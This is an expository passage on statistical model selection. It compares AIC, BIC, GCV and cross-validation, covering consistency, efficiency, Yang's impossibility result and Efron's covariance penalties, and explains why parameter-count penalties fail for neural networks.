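### BIC and its different aim

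The Bayesian information criterion, which Gideon Schwarz proposed in 1978, has the same first term as AIC and a heavier penalty:

BIC = −2 log L + p log n

BIC is designed to find the candidate with the highest posterior probability, starting from equal probabilities for all. That probability depends on the likelihood averaged over a prior distribution for the parameters, not on L, the likelihood at the best-fitting values θ̂. With n observations, the likelihood is high only within a region around θ̂ whose width in each of the p directions is proportional to 1/√n. The average is therefore roughly L × n^(−p/2), times a factor that approaches a constant as n grows. Dropping that factor and taking minus twice the logarithm gives BIC.

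BIC's penalty per parameter exceeds AIC's once n reaches 8. It is 4.6 at 100 observations and 13.8 at a million. Cavanaugh and Neath suggest AIC for predicting new outcomes and BIC for describing the main influences on an outcome. With more data, subtle effects can be estimated well enough to improve predictions, and AIC increasingly selects models that include them.

The next table scores the three regressions from the Cp example, with 100 observations. It omits constants that are the same for every model.

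| Parameters | RSS | Cp | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 130 | 36 | 32.2 | 32.7 | 40.1 |
| 6 | 97 | 9 | 9.0 | 10.2 | 24.6 |
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 17.7 | 29.5 | 69.8 |

All four criteria select the six-parameter model, but by very different margins. AIC would select the largest model, which has 20 parameters, if its RSS were below about 73. For AICc the RSS would have to be below 66, and for BIC below 51. At an RSS of 70, AIC would select the largest model, while AICc and BIC would still select the six-parameter model.

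In a popular guide, Kenneth Burnham and David Anderson treat models within 2 units of the lowest AIC as well supported, and those more than 10 units above it as having essentially no support. These cut-offs stay the same however many parameters separate the models, although chance differences in AIC, like those in Cp, grow with that number.

### Models that are not nested

Statisticians disagree about whether AIC can compare models that are not nested, meaning that neither is a special case of the other. *Bandwidth selection with a frequency-domain version of the AIC* (2026) says that AIC-like criteria are designed only for nested models. Cavanaugh and Neath recommend AIC for non-nested comparisons, such as between a normal and a gamma distribution, provided the analyst keeps every constant in the likelihoods. The models must also predict the same outcome, so AIC cannot compare a model of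 y with a model of log y.

The derivation does not require nested models, because it estimates each model's expected log-likelihood separately. But comparisons between non-nested models can be much noisier. Each training log-likelihood contains a chance deviation, ℓ(θ₀) − Q(θ₀), whose size grows with √n. If two nested models both contain the true distribution, their best versions are the same distribution and the deviations cancel. For a normal and a gamma model, the deviations generally do not cancel, and they can be much larger than a penalty difference of a few units. This is a good reason to distrust small AIC differences between unlike models. Large differences are still informative, since a real gap in expected log-likelihood grows in proportion to n.

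### Consistency and efficiency

A criterion is consistent if the probability that it selects the smallest correct candidate approaches 1 as n grows. AIC is not consistent. Adding one useless parameter raises 2 log L by a random amount that follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, and AIC accepts the parameter if the increase exceeds 2. *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) notes, for models of randomly moving systems, that the probability of accepting it is about 16% at any large sample size, which matches the 15.73% Mallows found for Cp. BIC's threshold is log n, so the probability falls to 3.2% at 100 observations and 0.24% at 10,000.

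The penalty does not have to grow as fast as BIC's. In factor analysis, which explains many measured variables by a few hidden ones, *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) shows that the log-likelihood gain from superfluous factors grows no faster than log log n. The penalty must therefore increase with n to offset this gain, but it can increase slowly. The Hannan–Quinn criterion, which Edward Hannan and Barry Quinn introduced in 1979 for time series, uses a penalty of slightly more than 2 log log n per parameter for this reason.

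A model's excess error is its prediction error minus the noise variance, which no model can avoid. A selection criterion is asymptotically efficient if the ratio of the selected model's excess error to the best candidate's approaches 1 as the sample grows. This is more demanding than comparing total errors. Ding and colleagues give the example of an analyst who fits three lags when the true autoregression has two. In large samples the two models' total errors become equal, but the two-lag model's excess error is still only two-thirds of the three-lag model's.

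Ritei Shibata proved in 1980 and 1981 that AIC is efficient when the truth is too complex for any candidate to capture and larger models keep getting closer to it. This is surprising because the derivation of AIC assumes a correct model. Zhang and colleagues explain that when every candidate is wrong, the differences in their real errors grow with n and become much larger than the chance variation in their scores. BIC is not efficient in that setting because its heavier penalty leaves out terms that would improve the predictions. When several candidates are correct, BIC finds the smallest one and is efficient, while AIC keeps adding useless terms some of the time.

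Ding and colleagues simulated both situations with time series of 500 observations and repeated the simulations 100 times. The candidate models were autoregressions with up to 15 lags. Efficiency in the table is the best candidate's excess error divided by the selected model's, so a value of 1 means the selected model did as well as the best candidate.

| True process | AIC efficiency | BIC efficiency | AIC mean lags | BIC mean lags |
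|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression with 3 lags | 0.78 | 0.99 | 3.95 | 3.01 |
| Moving average (no finite autoregression is correct) | 0.77 | 0.56 | 9.34 | 5.39 |
| Autoregression with 10 lags | 0.71 | 0.55 | 6.99 | 4.02 |

In the 10-lag series, the most instructive for practice, AIC led to better predictions than BIC even though the true model was among the candidates, as the theory behind BIC requires. The 500 observations were too few to estimate all ten coefficients well, and BIC dropped too many of them. The existence of a true model therefore matters less than whether the sample is large enough for that model to predict best.

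### Why no criterion has both strengths

Efficiency describes what happens as n grows while the truth stays fixed. Minimax-rate optimality is a stricter standard, based on the worst case over all possible parameter values at each sample size. A criterion meets it if its worst-case error shrinks as fast as that of the best possible method, as AIC's does in many regression problems. Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that no consistent criterion can meet this standard, and that averaging the models by their posterior probabilities doesn't either.

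Casella and Consonni (2009), in *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction*, explain the proof in the simplest case, a choice between no slope and one slope. A consistent criterion must reject a useless slope with a probability approaching 1, so its threshold for the t-statistic must grow without limit as n increases. If the true slope, measured in standard errors, is half that threshold, the criterion will almost always set it to zero. The resulting error, relative to the error from estimating the slope, then grows without limit, in proportion to the square of the threshold.

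BIC's threshold is √(log n). If the true slope lies exactly there, BIC drops it about half the time, which makes the expected error at least ½ log n times that of always keeping the slope. That minimum multiple is 2.3 at 100 observations and 6.9 at a million. AIC's threshold is √2 at every sample size, and its worst multiple is always the 1.65 that Mallows calculated. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) proves that the conflict also arises in choosing the number of components in a mixture.

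Casella and Consonni consider Yang's worst cases extreme, even pathological, because the slope has to shrink at just the right rate as the data accumulate. If it always stayed slightly above the threshold, a consistent criterion would almost always find it. They show that a criterion can have both properties if such sequences are excluded. Their objection is fair for one fixed effect and an ever-growing sample, but an analyst has a single sample, and with many weak effects some are likely to lie near or below the threshold. Yang's worst case is then a realistic risk for prediction.

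Some methods come close to combining the strengths of AIC and BIC. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), a method called the switch distribution is consistent and predicts within a factor of order log log n of the best rate. Yang's theorem also does not rule out a criterion that is efficient whether or not a candidate model is correct, since efficiency is the weaker standard. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) proposes an index that estimates from the data whether a candidate is correct, so that the analyst can use BIC if one is and AIC if none is. The bridge criterion of Ding and colleagues has a penalty proportional to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/p, so each added parameter increases the penalty by less than the one before. It considers only models no larger than the one AIC selects. In their three simulations, its efficiency was 0.93, 0.76 and 0.67, each time below that of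 the better of AIC and BIC but much closer to the better than to the worse.

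## Held-out error and cross-validation, and their link to AIC

Measuring error on held-out data is closely related to using a penalty, as Cp and AIC do. In large samples, leaving out one observation at a time usually selects the same model as AIC, and leaving out a larger share of the data acts like a heavier penalty.

### Three ways to hold out data

In a single split, the analyst divides the n observations at random into a training set and a validation set, fits each candidate to the training set, and picks the one with the lowest average loss on the validation set. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2010) traces this method to a 1931 paper in psychology. The method needs only one fit per candidate, but that fit doesn't use the validation observations.

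In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst splits the data into k equal parts, called folds. For each fold, the analyst fits the model to the other k − 1 folds and predicts the outcomes in the one left out. The estimate of prediction error is the average loss over all n observations. This takes k fits and uses every observation for both fitting and testing. *Estimating Error* gives an example with 100 observations and ten folds, in which the error on a single fold ranged from 0.056 to 0.178. Averaging over the folds is useful because any one of these small validation sets could have been misleading.

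Leave-one-out cross-validation makes each observation its own fold. It takes n fits, each to n − 1 observations, and involves no random division of the data.

All three methods estimate the error of a model fitted to fewer than n observations. Arlot and Celisse show that the expected value of the estimate depends only on the number of observations used in each fit. The effect is easy to calculate for a correct least-squares model with 20 normally distributed inputs, no intercept and a noise variance of 1. A formula in Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), *Cross-validation*, implies that the expected random-input error after fitting to m observations is 1 + 20/(m − 21). With 100 observations in total, this gives:

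| Method | Fits | Observations per fit | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single split in half | 1 | 50 | 1.69 |
| 5-fold | 5 | 80 | 1.34 |
| 10-fold | 10 | 90 | 1.29 |
| Leave-one-out | 100 | 99 | 1.26 |

The expected error of a model fitted to all 100 observations is 1.25. The estimates are too high because they come from fits to fewer observations, and this model, like most, predicts better with more data. Ten-fold cross-validation overstates the error by 0.037 here, but by only 0.004 for a model with three parameters. Because the bias is larger for larger models, ten-fold cross-validation slightly favours small ones.

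More folds reduce this bias, but their effect on the variance of the estimate depends on the fitting method. For simple linear regression, Arlot and Celisse report a large-sample formula in which the part of the variance that depends on the number of folds is proportional to 11 for two folds, 4.5 for ten and 4 for leave-one-out. Ten folds therefore give most of the possible reduction in variance. For unstable methods, whose predictions change a lot when a few observations change, leave-one-out can have higher variance. The method that estimates error best is also not always the best for selecting models. In Breiman and Spector's simulations, leave-one-out estimated error best, but ten-fold cross-validation chose better models.

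### What held-out error does and does not require

Computing a held-out loss requires only predictions and outcomes. The analyst does not need a likelihood, an estimate of the noise variance or a parameter count, and the fit does not have to maximize any objective. A model whose training stopped early, or whose parameters are redundant, violates the assumptions behind AIC, but its validation error can be interpreted in the same way as any other model's. Arlot and Celisse add that cross-validation, unlike Cp, adapts to noise whose variance differs between inputs.

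The validation observations must come from the same population as future cases and be independent of the training observations. Neighbouring values in a time series are often correlated, so a flexible model can predict a left-out value by following the noise in the values beside it. Cross-validation then tends to select models that overfit. A common remedy is to remove from the training data the observations close to each validation point, leaving a gap long enough for the correlation to fade.

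Within each fold, the analyst must also repeat any step that uses the outcomes. This includes model selection if the analyst wants to know the selected model's error. With 20 candidates, ten-fold cross-validation takes 200 fits. Repeating the whole selection inside each of ten outer folds takes about 2,000.

### Choosing among K candidates fixed in advance

Selection by validation error can still go wrong by chance, and a simple bound limits how badly. Suppose an analyst has K classifiers, all fitted without the validation set, and m validation examples. The measured accuracy of each classifier is an average of m independent ones and zeros, for right and wrong answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this average differs from the true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2mε²). The probability that this happens to at least one of the K classifiers is at most K times as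 large, which is known as the union bound. Setting 2K exp(−2mε²) equal to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √(log(40K) / 2m)

With 10,000 validation examples, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one classifier, 2.3 points for 1,000 classifiers and 3.0 points for a million. With 95% probability, all the measured accuracies are within this margin of the true accuracies. If so, the selected classifier's true accuracy is at most two margins below the best candidate's, or 4.6 points for 1,000 candidates, because each of the two measurements can be off by one margin.

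The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. Twenty variables have about a million subsets, and the ordinary Cp penalty would be far too small for a search over all of them. On a validation set, the same search only doubles the margin. The bound assumes that the analyst fixed the candidates in advance, so it does not cover models designed after seeing earlier validation scores.

Hoeffding's inequality covers the noisiest case, an accuracy of 50%, so its margins are wider than necessary for good classifiers. If the true accuracies are all near 95%, a normal approximation gives margins of about 0.4 percentage points for one classifier and 0.9 for 1,000.

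Comparisons between similar models are often more precise still, because the models tend to get the same examples right and wrong. Suppose two classifiers score 95.0% and 95.3% on the same 10,000 examples, and on 2% of them one classifier is right and the other wrong. Only those 200 examples affect the difference, which has a standard error of √(0.02/10,000), or 0.14 points. Testing the classifiers on two separate sets of 10,000 would have given a standard error of 0.30 points. The 0.3-point gap is therefore about two standard errors in the paired comparison but only one in the unpaired one. Pairing helps less when the models are less alike, and not at all if their mistakes are independent.

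### Leave-one-out from a single fit

For least squares, leave-one-out does not require n fits. Let ỹᵢ be the prediction for observation i from a model fitted without it. Suppose we replaced the outcome yᵢ with ỹᵢ and refitted to all n observations. The fit without observation i already minimises the squared error on the others, and it passes exactly through the replaced point, so the refit would give the same model and still predict ỹᵢ at xᵢ.

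The refit uses the same weights as the original fit, because the weights depend only on the inputs. Let hᵢ be the leverage of observation i, the weight that its outcome has in its own fitted value. Replacing yᵢ with ỹᵢ changes the fitted value from ŷᵢ to ŷᵢ + hᵢ(ỹᵢ − yᵢ), and this must equal ỹᵢ. Rearranging gives

yᵢ − ỹᵢ = (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ)

The leave-one-out error is therefore the ordinary residual divided by 1 − hᵢ. If an outcome supplies half the weight in its own prediction, its residual doubles. The whole estimate needs only one fit:

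leave-one-out error = (1/n) Σ [(yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ)]²

The same formula holds for ridge regression with a fixed amount of shrinkage.

Generalised cross-validation (GCV), which Peter Craven and Grace Wahba introduced in 1979, replaces each leverage with the average leverage. The leverages add up to p, so the average is p/n:

GCV = (RSS/n) / (1 − p/n)²

Carnegie Mellon University's notes approximate the factor 1/(1 − p/n)² by 1 + 2p/n, which gives a penalty like that of Cp. Shao (1997), in *An Asymptotic Theory for Linear Model Selection*, uses an exact expansion, 1 + 2p/(n − p) + p²/(n − p)². Multiplying it by RSS/n and writing σ̂² for RSS/(n − p) gives

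GCV = RSS/n + 2σ̂²p/n + σ̂²p²/(n(n − p))

The first two terms are Cp on the scale of prediction error, except that the noise is estimated separately from each candidate model. This causes no problem here because GCV does not divide RSS by that estimate.

The third term is negligible when p is much smaller than n. Otherwise it moves the estimate from fixed-input error towards random-input error. For a correct model with 100 observations, 20 parameters and a noise variance of 1, the three terms average 0.80, 0.40 and 0.05. The first two add up to the fixed-input error, 1.20, and adding the third gives 1.25, almost exactly the random-input error when the inputs are normally distributed. If the inputs have long tails, the random-input error is higher, but GCV does not reflect the increase because it depends only on RSS, n and p. Leave-one-out uses the individual leverages, so it can capture some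 of the increase.

For the three regressions in the Cp example, GCV is 1.38, 1.10 and 1.25, compared with 1.36, 1.09 and 1.20 from Cp, so both select the six-parameter model. When p equals n, RSS and 1 − p/n are both zero, so GCV is undefined.

### Stone's link to AIC

The connection extends beyond least squares. Stone (1977), in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*, considered leave-one-out with the log-likelihood as the measure of success. Let θ̂₍₋ᵢ₎ be the maximum likelihood estimate without observation i. The leave-one-out log-likelihood is

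A = Σ log f(yᵢ | θ̂₍₋ᵢ₎)

Let gᵢ be the gradient of observation i's log-likelihood at the full estimate θ̂, and let H be the curvature per observation, as in the derivation of AIC. At θ̂ the gradients of all n observations cancel. Removing observation i removes its pull gᵢ, so the estimate shifts the other way:

θ̂₍₋ᵢ₎ − θ̂ ≈ −H⁻¹gᵢ/n

To a first approximation, the log-likelihood of observation i changes by gᵢ times this shift, which is −gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ/n. The change is negative because the model loses the observation it was about to predict. Adding up the changes over all the observations gives

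A ≈ log L − (1/n) Σ gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

As n grows, the average on the right approaches Takeuchi's trace, tr(H⁻¹C). The trace equals p if the model is true, so −2A then approaches AIC. If the model is wrong, leave-one-out cross-validation applies Takeuchi's correction without requiring estimates of H and C.

The earlier example, with an assumed variance of 1 and a true variance of 4, illustrates this. When the analyst fits only a mean, every leverage is 1/n, so the squared leave-one-out errors add up to 4n²/(n − 1) on average. This is very close to 4(n + 1), the expected total on new data. Leave-one-out therefore applies the correct penalty of 4, while AIC applies a penalty of 1.

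Stone called his argument heuristic. It assumes a smooth likelihood with a unique maximum, and a sample large enough that removing one observation barely moves the estimate. When these conditions fail, the analyst can still compute the leave-one-out score by refitting the model, but the score may not be close to AIC.

Leave-one-out also shares AIC's tendency to keep useless parameters. Stone showed that if two nested models are both true and the larger has d extra parameters, the larger model's leave-one-out score exceeds the smaller's by about X/2 − d, where X is a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom. With one extra parameter, leave-one-out therefore picks the larger model as often as AIC does.

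### How the held-out share sets the penalty

Leaving out more data makes the implied penalty heavier. Suppose a least-squares analyst repeatedly leaves out d of the n observations and averages the errors over many splits. For a correct model, each fit uses n − d observations, so the expected held-out error is about σ² + σ²p/(n − d). The expected training error of the full fit is σ² − σ²p/n. The difference between them is the penalty that cross-validation implicitly adds to the training error:

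(σ²p/n) × [n/(n − d) + 1]

Shao proved that the factor in brackets, which is 2 for Cp, determines how this kind of cross-validation behaves in large samples. The factor is about 2 for leave-one-out, 2.1 for holding out 10% of the data, 3 for holding out half and 11 for holding out 90%. With 100 observations, BIC's penalty of 4.6 per parameter corresponds to holding out about 72%.

The consequences match those for AIC and BIC. In *Linear Model Selection by Cross-validation* (1993), Shao showed that leave-one-out does not reliably find the best linear model even with unlimited data. Leaving out more observations fixes this, but the held-out share has to approach 100% as n grows, while the number of training observations also keeps growing. His 1997 paper adds that the heavy penalty from holding out so much data suits problems in which some candidate of fixed size is correct.

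Shao tested the methods on regressions with 40 observations and five possible coefficients, repeating each simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method selected the best model. The BIC-type criterion has a penalty of log n per parameter and takes its noise estimate from the full model.

| Non-zero coefficients | AIC | Leave-one-out | BIC-type | Leaving out 25 of 40 |
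|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 57 | 48 | 80 | 93 |
| 5 of 5 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 95 |

Leaving out 25 observations should give a penalty of 3.7 per parameter, almost the same as the BIC-type criterion, yet it favoured small models more strongly. This is probably because the formula assumes many training observations per parameter, and here each fit had only 15 observations for up to five coefficients.

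Leaving out even one observation can remove a large share of the relevant data. In another of Shao's examples, the observations fall into many groups of r each, and the analyst must choose between one overall mean and a separate mean for each group. With r = 2 and a noise variance of 1, using separate means adds 0.5 to the squared error. Leave-one-out estimates this increase as 1, because only one observation remains to estimate the group's mean. If the true group means have a variance of 0.9 around the overall mean, leave-one-out therefore selects the overall mean, whose excess error is 0.9, compared with 0.5 for separate means.

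The requirement to hold out nearly all the data applies to choosing between two correct models. Yang (2007), in *Consistency of Cross Validation*, proved that this requirement disappears when at least one of the competing methods is nonparametric, meaning roughly that its flexibility grows with the data. Such a method's error shrinks more slowly than that of a correct model with a fixed number of parameters, so the gap between the methods is easier to detect. The training set can then be as large as the validation set, and sometimes much larger. With plenty of data, the trade-off between training and validation is mild anyway, since 1% of a million observations provides 10,000 validation examples.

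### Efron's case for covariance penalties

If cross-validation and penalties often agree on average, the less variable method should be preferable. Efron argued in 2004 that the penalty is less variable, provided it comes from a believable model of the data. He meant penalties based on the covariance between each outcome and its own fitted value, the quantity in the optimism theorem.

Cross-validation estimates the optimism for one observation as the rise in loss when the analyst leaves that observation out. This rise depends on the outcome that occurred. Efron held the other n − 1 outcomes fixed and averaged the rise over all the outcomes possible at that input under a model, which gave approximately the covariance penalty. Cross-validation is therefore a noisier version of the penalty. Statisticians call this kind of improvement by averaging Rao–Blackwellisation.

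When no formula gives the covariance, Efron estimates it by simulation. He generates new outcomes from a fitted model, refits the prediction method to each simulated data set and measures how closely each fitted value follows its own outcome. In *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error*, he tried this on simulated data based on 200 transplant patients, using a 17-parameter logistic regression to predict anaemia. Over 100 simulations, the root-mean-square error in the estimated total loss was 34.8 for the covariance penalty and 48.8 for cross-validation.

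This comparison favoured the penalty in two ways. Efron generated the data from a logistic regression, the same kind of model he used to compute the penalty. He also judged both methods against the error at the training inputs, while cross-validation estimates the error at new ones. The penalty also took more computation, with 400 refits per data set compared with 20 for cross-validation.

The main objection is that the model's credibility is in doubt during model selection. In *Comment*, a discussion of Efron's article, Zhang (2004) pointed out that the model that generates the simulated outcomes can be built in more than one way, and that a poor choice can bias the penalty, especially with complex or correlated data. Another discussant tested the simulated penalty on models chosen by AIC. In one setting it understated the total error by 21.0 on average, compared with 4.1 for a rival method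 that relies less on a single model. In another setting the biases were 0.3 and 1.6, and the simulated penalty was slightly more accurate overall.

Efron accepted that the greater precision comes "at the expense of increased assumptions". He wrote that a wrong model tends to make the penalty too small, and he suggested simulating from a larger model than the one being assessed, which reduces this bias but makes the penalty more variable. Cross-validation, he wrote, remains nearly unbiased whatever the truth, and he credited its popularity to this. His argument is therefore strongest for small data sets from well-understood processes. With more data, the variance of cross-validation falls, but the bias from a wrong model can remain.

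### Whose error cross-validation estimates

In Efron's simulations, the cross-validation estimate had a correlation of −0.58 with the fitted model's true error, so it tended to be high when that error was unusually low.

Bates and colleagues explain why cross-validation can't show whether a particular fitted model is better or worse than average, at least for a correct least-squares model with normal noise. The fitted model's true error depends on how far its coefficients are from the right values, while the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, as the leave-one-out formula shows. With normal noise and given inputs, the coefficients and residuals are independent. The estimate is therefore independent of the model's true error, and is no more informative about it than an estimate computed from a separate set of outcomes at the same inputs.

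Cross-validation therefore estimates the average error of models fitted to many training sets of about the same size. In the earlier example with 100 observations and 20 parameters, that average is 1.25, and the errors of individual fitted models vary around it with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Cross-validation and Cp both depend only on the residuals, and neither can detect these differences, so this limitation is not a reason to prefer a penalty over cross-validation. It also matters little for choosing among fitting methods, where the average error is a reasonable target.

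The uncertainty of a cross-validation estimate causes more trouble in practice. Analysts often compute its standard error as if the n held-out losses were independent, but each observation also helps fit the models that predict others. Bates and colleagues simulated a logistic regression with 90 observations and 1,000 inputs, using a penalty to keep most coefficients at zero. The usual 90% confidence intervals missed the true error 31% of the time and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. No formula can give an unbiased estimate of the variance from a single round of cross-validation, so Bates and colleagues propose repeating cross-validation within subsets of the data.

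A single validation set avoids both problems if the analyst uses the model fitted to the training set without refitting it to all the data. Given that model, the validation losses are independent, and their average estimates the error of the model the analyst will use.

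## Why neural network researchers turned to validation error

CIFAR-10 is a widely used set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The simplest classifier for it has no parameters and gives every class a probability of one tenth. Its log-likelihood on the training images is −50,000 × log 10, so its AIC, which equals −2 log L when there are no parameters, is about 230,259. A network that gave the correct class of every training image a probability of 1 would reduce −2 log L to zero. A better fit can therefore lower AIC by at most about 230,259, while the penalty for a network with 134 million parameters is about 268 million. That network has a far worse AIC than guessing, and any network with more than about 115,000 parameters also has a worse AIC than guessing, however well it fits. BIC adds 10.8 per parameter at this sample size, which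 lowers the limit to about 21,000.

Networks with this many parameters can nevertheless classify more than 90% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. AIC's penalty is too large for them by a factor of thousands. Suppose a network fits the training images perfectly and has an average loss of 0.3 on new ones. Its log-likelihood would be 15,000 lower on 50,000 new images than on the training images. AIC estimates this gap as p, which is 134 million, about 9,000 times too large.

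The problem persists even with large datasets. With n training examples and K classes, AIC ranks any network with more than n log K parameters below uniform random guessing. The ImageNet challenge has 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, so the limit is about 8.9 million parameters. Many standard ImageNet classifiers have more than 20 million.

The derivation of AIC assumes a single best parameter value, an invertible curvature matrix, a fit that reaches the maximum of the likelihood, and a sample that is large relative to the number of parameters. Neural networks can violate all four assumptions. Researchers had identified most of these problems by the early 1990s, when networks were much smaller and penalizing the raw parameter count was less unreasonable.

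### Surplus hidden units

A feedforward network passes its inputs through one or more layers of hidden units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a smooth curve such as tanh, which rises from −1 to 1. The smallest example has one input and one hidden unit:

f(x) = a tanh(bx)

Suppose the outcomes are pure noise around zero, so the best prediction is zero everywhere. Setting either a or b to 0 gives that prediction, whatever the value of the other. The best parameter values therefore form two crossing lines instead of a single point, which makes the model singular.

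The curvature matrix H depends on how the prediction responds to each parameter. The derivative of f with respect to a is tanh(bx), and the derivative with respect to b is ax/cosh²(bx). When a = 0, the hidden unit contributes nothing to the prediction. The derivative with respect to b is then zero at every input, so the data contain no information about b. With normal noise of variance σ², the only non-zero entry of H is the diagonal entry for a, which equals E[tanh²(bx)]/σ². H therefore has no inverse, and the covariance H⁻¹/n in AIC's derivation does not exist.

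The optimism theorem still applies, so we can work out the correct penalty. If b were fixed in advance, only a would need fitting and the correct count would be 1. Fitting b as well raises the count, because the fit can then choose the shape that best matches the noise. The increase is less than 1 because the shapes are much alike, ranging only from a straight line at small b to a single step at large b. With normally distributed inputs and a large sample, the correct count is about 1.5, so AIC's count of 2 is too high.

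AIC's count can also be too low. Consider two hidden units with offsets:

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + a₂ tanh(b₂x + c₂)

This network has six parameters. Two steep steps in opposite directions make a narrow bump, which can cancel the noise in any single observation. Among 1,000 observations with normal noise, the largest squared noise value averages about 12σ². If the true function is zero, the correct parameter count is therefore at least 12, twice the six that AIC uses, and it grows with the number of observations.

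Swapping two hidden units leaves a network's predictions unchanged, and so does reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh unit. In a network with one layer of ten such units, a typical function can be produced by about 3.7 billion equivalent weight settings. These settings cause little trouble on their own, because each is a separate peak of the likelihood, and the usual expansion of the likelihood works around any one of them. The expansion fails when units duplicate each other or contribute nothing to the output, because the equivalent settings then form continuous lines. Statisticians have since developed criteria for models with this problem, which are called singular models.

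### Stopping, noise estimates and accuracy

Researchers often stop training a neural network before the training error reaches its minimum, a technique called early stopping. Weight decay, also common, adds a multiple of the squared weights to the training loss, as ridge regression does. In both cases the fitted weights do not maximise the likelihood. *A New Information Criterion Combined with Cross-Validation Method to Estimate Generalization Capability* (Wada and Kawato, 1992) concluded that researchers should not apply AIC directly to networks trained by backpropagation, the standard gradient-based method. The paper extended AIC to weights that do not maximise the likelihood, but calculating the new criterion required cross-validation.

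AIC also doesn't help in deciding when to stop training. If an analyst saves the network at 100 points during training, all 100 versions have the same number of parameters, so AIC ranks them by training loss alone and will usually pick the last. The same problem arises in choosing the strength of weight decay, which doesn't change the number of parameters either.

Early stopping seems to matter most for networks with surplus hidden units. Fukumizu (1998), in *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, trained networks with two hidden units on 100 examples and averaged the results over 30 training sets. When the true function needed both units, long training did no meaningful harm. When the true function was zero, the error on new data fell and then clearly rose as training continued. Fukumizu derived the same pattern for networks whose hidden units are linear. Partway through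 training, surplus units contribute less to the fit than they do at the likelihood's maximum, so the network has fitted less noise.

Cp and AIC have another problem when a regression network can fit the training data exactly. Cp estimates the noise from the residuals of the largest model, which are then all zero. The version of AIC that estimates the variance separately for each model contains n log(RSS/n), which falls without limit as RSS approaches zero. That version would always select a network with no training error, however many parameters it has, which is the opposite of the result on CIFAR-10.

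Researchers often judge classifiers by accuracy, which can rank models differently from the likelihood. Suppose one classifier gets 90 of 100 two-class cases right and always assigns its chosen class a probability of 0.8, for a total log loss of 36.2. A second classifier gets 93 right but always assigns its chosen class a probability of 0.999. Its total log loss is 48.4, almost all of it from the seven mistakes. If the two have the same number of parameters, the first has the lower AIC, although the second makes fewer errors. With a validation set, researchers can compare models by whichever loss they care about, including the error rate.

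### Stopping on held-out data

Morgan and Bourlard's 1989 paper *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets* noted that AIC could penalise the complexity of autoregressions, but that for feedforward networks "we do not currently have such a measure". One rule of thumb at the time, from the engineer Bernard Widrow, was to use ten training samples per weight. Morgan and Bourlard tested networks trained with fewer samples per weight than this.

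Their first experiment used 64 artificial training patterns in 16 classes, with four numbers describing each pattern. For the test set, they added fresh noise to the same 64 underlying points. They trained networks with 4 to 128 hidden units for 10,000 passes through the data and checked test accuracy along the way. The table gives some results for the less noisy version of the problem, where guessing would get about 6% right.

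| Hidden units | Weights per training number | Test accuracy, 5,000 passes | Test accuracy, 10,000 passes | Training accuracy, 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.62 | 34.5% | 33.3% | 62.2% |
| 64 | 5.0 | 40.8% | 33.6% | 86.9% |
| 128 | 10.0 | 40.5% | 28.1% | 91.1% |

After 5,000 passes, the largest network was nearly as accurate as any other. After another 5,000, its test accuracy had fallen by 12 points, while the smallest of the three had lost about one. The number of weights mattered much less than the combination of many weights and long training, which a penalty based on p alone cannot account for.

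The second experiment used real German speech from one speaker. The networks assigned short frames of sound to 50 phonemes, with 26,767 frames for training and 26,702 for testing. Morgan and Bourlard checked the test accuracy after every pass, took smaller steps when it fell, and stopped when it no longer improved. Accuracy peaked at 62.7% with 20 hidden units. With 200 hidden units and 9.3 parameters per training frame, it was still 59.6%. They concluded that researchers should set the size of a network and the length of training by testing on independent data.

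Morgan and Bourlard had used the test frames to decide when to stop training, so the reported accuracies could have been too high. They checked this by repeating the procedure with a third set of data that played no part in training, and found no significant difference. A large bias would have been surprising, because there were many test frames and few decisions were based on them.

### Moody's effective number of parameters

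Other researchers tried to repair the penalty. Moody (1991), in *The Effective Number of Parameters*, derived a version of the optimism formula for nonlinear models with weight decay:

expected test error ≈ expected training error + 2σ²_eff p_eff(λ)/n

Here λ is the strength of the weight decay and σ²_eff is a weighted average of the noise variance, which equals σ² if the noise is the same at every input. The raw count p gives way to the effective number of parameters:

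p_eff(λ) = ½ trace(T U⁻¹ Tᵀ)

The matrix U contains the second derivatives of the training objective, including the weight decay, with respect to the weights. T shows how a change in each outcome changes the slope of the total training error with respect to each weight. For squared error, the product measures how far each fitted value moves when its own outcome changes and the network is refitted. To a first approximation, multiplying p_eff by σ² gives the summed covariance in the optimism theorem.

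The formula is simpler if the network's predictions are roughly linear in its weights near the fitted values. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the fitted values with respect to the weights, and let κ₁, …, κₚ be the eigenvalues of JᵀJ. With squared error and a decay term of λ times the sum of squared weights, the effective number is

p_lin(λ) = Σ κⱼ/(κⱼ + λ)

Each direction in the space of weights counts as a fraction of a parameter. A direction that strongly affects the predictions, with κ = 9λ, counts as 0.9, and one with κ = λ/9 counts as 0.1. A direction that has no effect, like b in the one-unit network when a = 0, counts as 0.

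Moody tested the theory on a small simulated problem. The true function was a sum of three sigmoids (S-shaped curves), the network had the same form, and each training set had 50 observations with uniform noise. He averaged the training and test errors over ten training sets, then used those averages and the known noise variance to solve the first formula for p_eff, the effective number of parameters. The full formula for p_eff matched this estimate to within experimental error at every strength of weight decay he tried. The linear approximation matched only when the decay was very strong.

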